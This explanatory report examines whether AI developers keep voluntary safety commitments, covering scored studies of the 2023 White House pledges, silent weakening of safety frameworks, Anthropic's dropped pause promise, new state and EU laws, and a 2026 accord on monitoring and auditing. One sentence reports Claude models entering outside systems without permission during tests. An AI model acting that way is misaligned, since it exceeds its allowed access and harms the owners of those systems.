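The industry responded to the criticism with outside checks and a system for disciplining companies that fell short. Andrew King, one of the two economists behind the original study, gave an encouraging account of these reforms in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* He wrote that newer research seemed to show a positive effect. But the article he cited on toxic chemicals appeared in 2005, the year certification became mandatory, so it could provide little evidence of the requirement's effect.

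Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. A likely reason is that the codes concerned management practices, so a plant could pass an audit by following the right procedures without reducing its emissions.

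Responsible Care is still running. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety and Sustainability By The Numbers 2024*, all of the council's more than 150 members take part, and outside auditors check nearly 1,200 facilities. The council also reports that the most serious category of safety incident has fallen by 19% since 2017, but gives no comparison with non-members. *Environmental Ethics*, a personal essay on the program, recounts that the industry abolished its Public Advisory Panel of outside critics in 2000 and a successor panel in 2006.

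The nuclear power industry had more success. After reviewing earlier research, King and Lenox attributed this partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that could punish a plant's owner. The industry's own inspection body twice gave the agency its assessment of a plant, and in one case the agency ordered a shutdown.

### Conditions for lasting and for working

A program is most likely to last if the company or industry needs it for its own purposes. Responsible Care has protected the reputation of chemical companies for 37 years. But a program's survival is weak evidence that it does any good, since Responsible Care has lasted without measurably affecting its members' pollution. Three other conditions matter more to whether a voluntary program changes what a company does.

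The promise has to specify a result that someone can check. Axon said it would not put face matching on its cameras, so anyone could see when police in Edmonton began to test it. Responsible Care asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, so a company could meet the requirement by using less office paper.

Outsiders also need information that the company doesn't control. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the program. DeepMind's health panel could hire its own experts, which gave it some of the same independence. There is no comparable public record of which products AI companies' reviewers approve, change or refuse.

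Finally, a company has to face consequences for breaking its promise. The best support for this comes from nuclear power, where a regulator backed the industry's inspectors. But that industry had few companies and little competition, which made cooperation easier. AI developers compete much harder, so they would probably need a stronger threat to keep an expensive promise. Resignations from Axon's board led the company to pause its armed drone, but it remained interested in the idea.

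## Whether the safety commitments made since 2023 have held

Since 2023 AI developers have made new promises, mostly about preventing disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies can show that they kept some of these promises, but when they revised their safety policies, they weakened existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthened them. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. California and the European Union now regulate such policies, whereas no law covered Google's AI Principles when Google wrote them.

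### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

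The companies promised to follow the commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the commitments, and it never set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

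Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if the researchers found evidence in material it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The averages also varied widely by commitment:

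| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Help meet society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
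| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Protecting them had the lowest average score under either figure Wang and colleagues reported, 17% in their summary or 22.9% in their detailed results. The gap matches the effect of changing the score of Palantir, a data analysis company, which they listed as 0% in one place and 100% in another.

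A company with a low score here may still have good security. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and describing defenses in detail could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators on weights, so other companies could probably have said more without much risk.

Some of the high scores were generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for identifying AI-generated audio and images, but several made no such products. The eight that did averaged 84%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

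Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own publications and excluded leaks and press reports, so the reported shortfall in computing power for the Superalignment team also did not count against OpenAI, which ranked first. They could not tell whether the commitments had changed what any company did, because a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway.

Two of the eight commitments resemble the programs of the 2010s. The one on societal risks had four indicators: safety research, privacy, child protection, and empowering trust and safety teams. Twelve companies earned the point for safety research, but only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their teams, which required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Google qualified because it had built trust and safety checks into its launch process. Its trust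 and safety department took in most of the Responsible Innovation team, so Google could break up its best-known ethics team and still keep this promise.

The commitment to help address society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, had three indicators. No company satisfied the one on helping citizens understand AI. Google, Microsoft and IBM, which all had AI for good programs from the 2010s, satisfied the other two, as did Meta, OpenAI and Salesforce. A company with an established grant program could meet much of this commitment without doing anything new. Work for social good remained separate from caution about a company's own products, as it had been in the 2010s. Anthropic, for example, scored zero on this commitment but got full marks for having people attack its models to test them.

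### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon, the developer must add filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft before releasing the model. Anthropic published one of the first frameworks in September 2023.

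Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than a promise to be socially beneficial, but many leave the hardest decisions open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

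The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop theirs. The scores also cover only what the documents contain, and a company may do more than it has written down. But most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, which makes it hard to hold a developer to its promise.

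### How companies revise their frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how much a reader could learn about a company's revisions from its own explanation of them. The study compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments through them.

Zhu called a change material if it altered the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what happens after a test. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for instance, while moving a sentence to another page is not. Zhu then put each material change into one of three groups:

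- **Announced:** the company's explanation tells readers that the commitment changed and in which direction.
- **Partly announced:** the explanation names the commitment or its general subject, but not how it changed.
- **Silent:** the explanation does not identify the change at all.

From these counts Zhu calculated a "silent revision rate" in two ways:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
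- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

For example, Microsoft's 2026 revision contained 21 material changes, of which the company announced 3, partly announced 5 and did not announce 13. The unannounced share is 86% (18 of 21) by the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 62% (13 of 21) by the lenient measure, which does not. One partly announced change concerned Microsoft's promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework, which went from every six months to at least every twelve. Microsoft's list of changes mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions could become half as frequent.

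For the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

The commitments themselves fared as follows. Zhu reported the weakened and new commitments directly, and the other two figures follow by subtraction:

| What happened to the commitment | Number |
|---|---|
| No material change | 231 |
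| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 230 |
| Strengthened | 76 |
| Newly added | 173 |

Zhu traced changes to 306 existing commitments and found that 230 of them (75%) were weakened or removed, including eight that moved to another document. Those 230 are about 43% of all 537 existing commitments, and about the same share didn't change. If the 173 additions also count as changes, weakened or removed commitments make up just under half of all changes.

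The additions don't necessarily make up for the losses, though. Meta alone added 57 commitments in one revision, and Zhu counts a statement that a company "may" do something as a commitment. A developer could add several such statements, remove one firm limit, and end up with a longer but less demanding framework.

Some of the weakened commitments were central to the frameworks. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number, but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, and kept only a clause that lets it choose whether to use outside testers. It left this off its list of twelve changes. Meta openly changed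 its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### Bad news left vague

Companies were less clear about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict rate, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the difference held within seven of the eight revisions. Under the lenient rate, the difference almost disappears, at 33% and 30%.

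The gap therefore comes from the partly announced changes, which account for 37% of weakenings but only 22% of strengthenings. Companies were about equally likely to mention the subject of a change whether it weakened or strengthened a commitment, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker. Zhu linked this pattern to decoupling, since an organization that displays a formal structure has a reason to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu drew no conclusion about intent, and the people who write these explanations may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

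The study's largest weakness is that a language model did much of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, made the first pass through all 710 commitments, including those of Anthropic and its competitors. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases but had also written the coding rules, and no other person coded the documents independently. The later checks also used Claude models.

Those checks give stronger support to the finding that most changes to existing commitments were weakenings than to the exact rates of unannounced changes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's final codes on what had happened to a commitment was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

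Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened when it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Leaving out these 54 mixed cases lowers the figure from 75% to 70%. Without a similar study of another industry, nobody can tell whether AI companies are unusually quiet about their revisions.

A company can avoid most of this problem by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Only Anthropic publishes such copies. It has done so for five of the seven revisions of its main framework, but not for the largest, which removed its promise to pause.

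### How Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and committed to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic changed this commitment in stages, and the table paraphrases the wording that Zhu collected.

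| Version | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | To act promptly to reduce the risk if it could not provide the required protections at once |
| 2.2, the last before version 3 | To pause training if a new model matched one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place |
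| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay development as needed if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up |

Anthropic had already weakened its broad 2023 promise in 2024, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's explanation at the time. Anthropic announced the 2026 change openly, but its explanation of version 3, at more than 14,000 words, still omitted 58 of the 86 material changes under the strict rate. One omitted change was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

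Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy. The first was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

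Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected the thresholds to help persuade other companies and governments to act together, but American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

Third, a single company might be unable to provide the protections needed for future models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the future requirements loose enough to meet easily, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

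Company representatives were blunter about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The uncertainty of the tests is a weak reason for removing the pause, because Anthropic said it had handled unclear results by applying the stronger safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. The difficulty of the future protections is also an odd reason, since the old policy prescribed a pause for that situation. The remaining argument is about competition. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might build the same systems, and Anthropic would lose the influence that comes with having a leading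 model. That argument is serious, but it was already available in 2023, when the company made the promise.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The policy had always allowed for revision. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider defending the change, points out that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the writer concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably ("binding ourselves to the mast"), and that the company was responsible for that impression.

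A commenter on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the internet forum LessWrong said the impression had come from Anthropic's staff. They recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often in conversations about whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting such commitments from any AI developer.

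These recollections are hard to verify, but the insider's concession makes them plausible. Anthropic probably did not breach the written policy, but it lost the benefit of a promise that employees, officials and the public had reason to think was firmer than its wording. Other developers will find it harder to gain trust with similar promises, even if they intend to keep them.

The old policy did produce some costly safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic began using its third level of protections, which included software that blocks dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company says the policy pushed it to develop these filters and it could afford them. It changed the policy before reaching the levels whose requirements it thought it might be unable to meet, so it never had to break its promise in public, as was also true of Google and its ban on weapons.

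Anthropic offered more information in place of the pause. It promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside experts reviewing the reports in some circumstances. Its models at the time did not yet require outside review, though it was running trial reviews. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress, but calls the goals nonbinding. Outsiders may learn more about the risks than they did under the old policy, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will pause if the risks are too high.

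### What California and the European Union require

Some of what developers once promised voluntarily is now required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues noted that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

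In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must keep a safety framework, assess it at least once a year, and give the EU's AI Office every update within five business days. They must also explain how and why the framework changed.

These rules make it harder for a developer to abandon its framework, but they leave much of the content up to the developer. The threat of a fine could encourage vaguer wording, because vague commitments are harder to violate. A developer could also keep its most ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic already has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it may have separated them for other reasons.

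Another risk is that a legal minimum can give companies that promise more a reason to do less, even if it raises the standard for companies that promise less. Microsoft, for example, lengthened the interval between its reviews to twelve months, the longest the European code allows, and said it was adjusting its schedule to match its regulatory obligations.

There is little sign so far that the laws have made revisions clearer. Zhu found a strict silent rate of 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterward. With so few revisions, the increase means little, but the rate did not fall sharply. Zhu attributes this to the laws' requirements, which let a company justify a revision in general terms without listing the commitments it weakened.

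Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. This would take little work. Older versions would also have to remain available. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check whether the list is complete.

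### The 2026 White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor should do the same. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

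The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. In October the government task force responsible for the accord began work and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

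The original text set no deadlines. After a meeting with the task force on December 3, the White House published these:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
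| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what it meant to empower a safety team. But the last promise is weaker than the others, because the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

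Stan (2026) also pointed out, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no completed audit a year later. The auditors also report to the company's own board, and if their findings stay inside the company, they can't put the same public pressure on it as DeepMind's health panel did.

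### How well the 2010s predict what comes next

The main reason to expect companies to abandon the newer promises, as they did the older ones, is that the newer ones can cost more to keep. When Google's reviewers refused a credit scoring deal, the company lost a customer. A developer that pauses work on its next model risks losing much of its future business, and the risk grows as competitors catch up. Google kept its ban on weapons for almost seven years, while Anthropic kept its commitment to pause unilaterally, which it narrowed over time, for less than two and a half.

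Several frameworks also allow exceptions based on competitors' behavior, which Google's ban on weapons did not. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Google DeepMind can consider how much risk its model would add to what competitors already offer. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has a lead. Each exception is reasonable by itself, since one company's restraint may prevent little harm if people can get the same capability elsewhere. Together, however, the exceptions could let the least careful developer lower the standards of the rest, a danger that Stelling and colleagues also saw.

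One argument that companies will keep their safety commitments is that these often protect the companies themselves. By contrast, the proposals Microsoft's ethics team made for Bing Image Creator would have most benefited artists, many of whom had no business with Microsoft. Securing model weights protects the developer's most valuable property, and controls that keep a model from breaking into other people's computers protect the developer from lawsuits and lost customers. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. Developers have reason to prevent more such incidents whether or not they have signed a commitment.

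This argument works best for harms that people can trace to the developer and that the developer could afford to pay for. It is weaker for a biological attack, because investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, and the damage could exceed the value of any company. Self-interest is therefore least reliable for preventing such disasters, which are the ones the frameworks were mainly written to prevent.

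Law is the more important difference from the 2010s. Google could drop its weapons clause by publishing a new web page. A large developer covered by California's law can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and give a reason, and it can be fined for violating what remains. This may not be enough, since even outside audits of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did not detectably reduce emissions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and still describes voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six and the one that actually governs the most capable systems. That is one researcher's judgment, but it is consistent with the new laws, under which a company's own framework still largely determines what it has to do.

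The programs of the 2010s are therefore a better comparison for promises to stop development than for promises to test or report. Developers can publish a risk report without giving up a product, and the law increasingly requires them to publish something. No law described here forces a developer to pause because a competitor has better safeguards or because its own safeguards are not ready. When a company would lose its competitive position by pausing, the decision still rests mostly with the people who would bear that loss.
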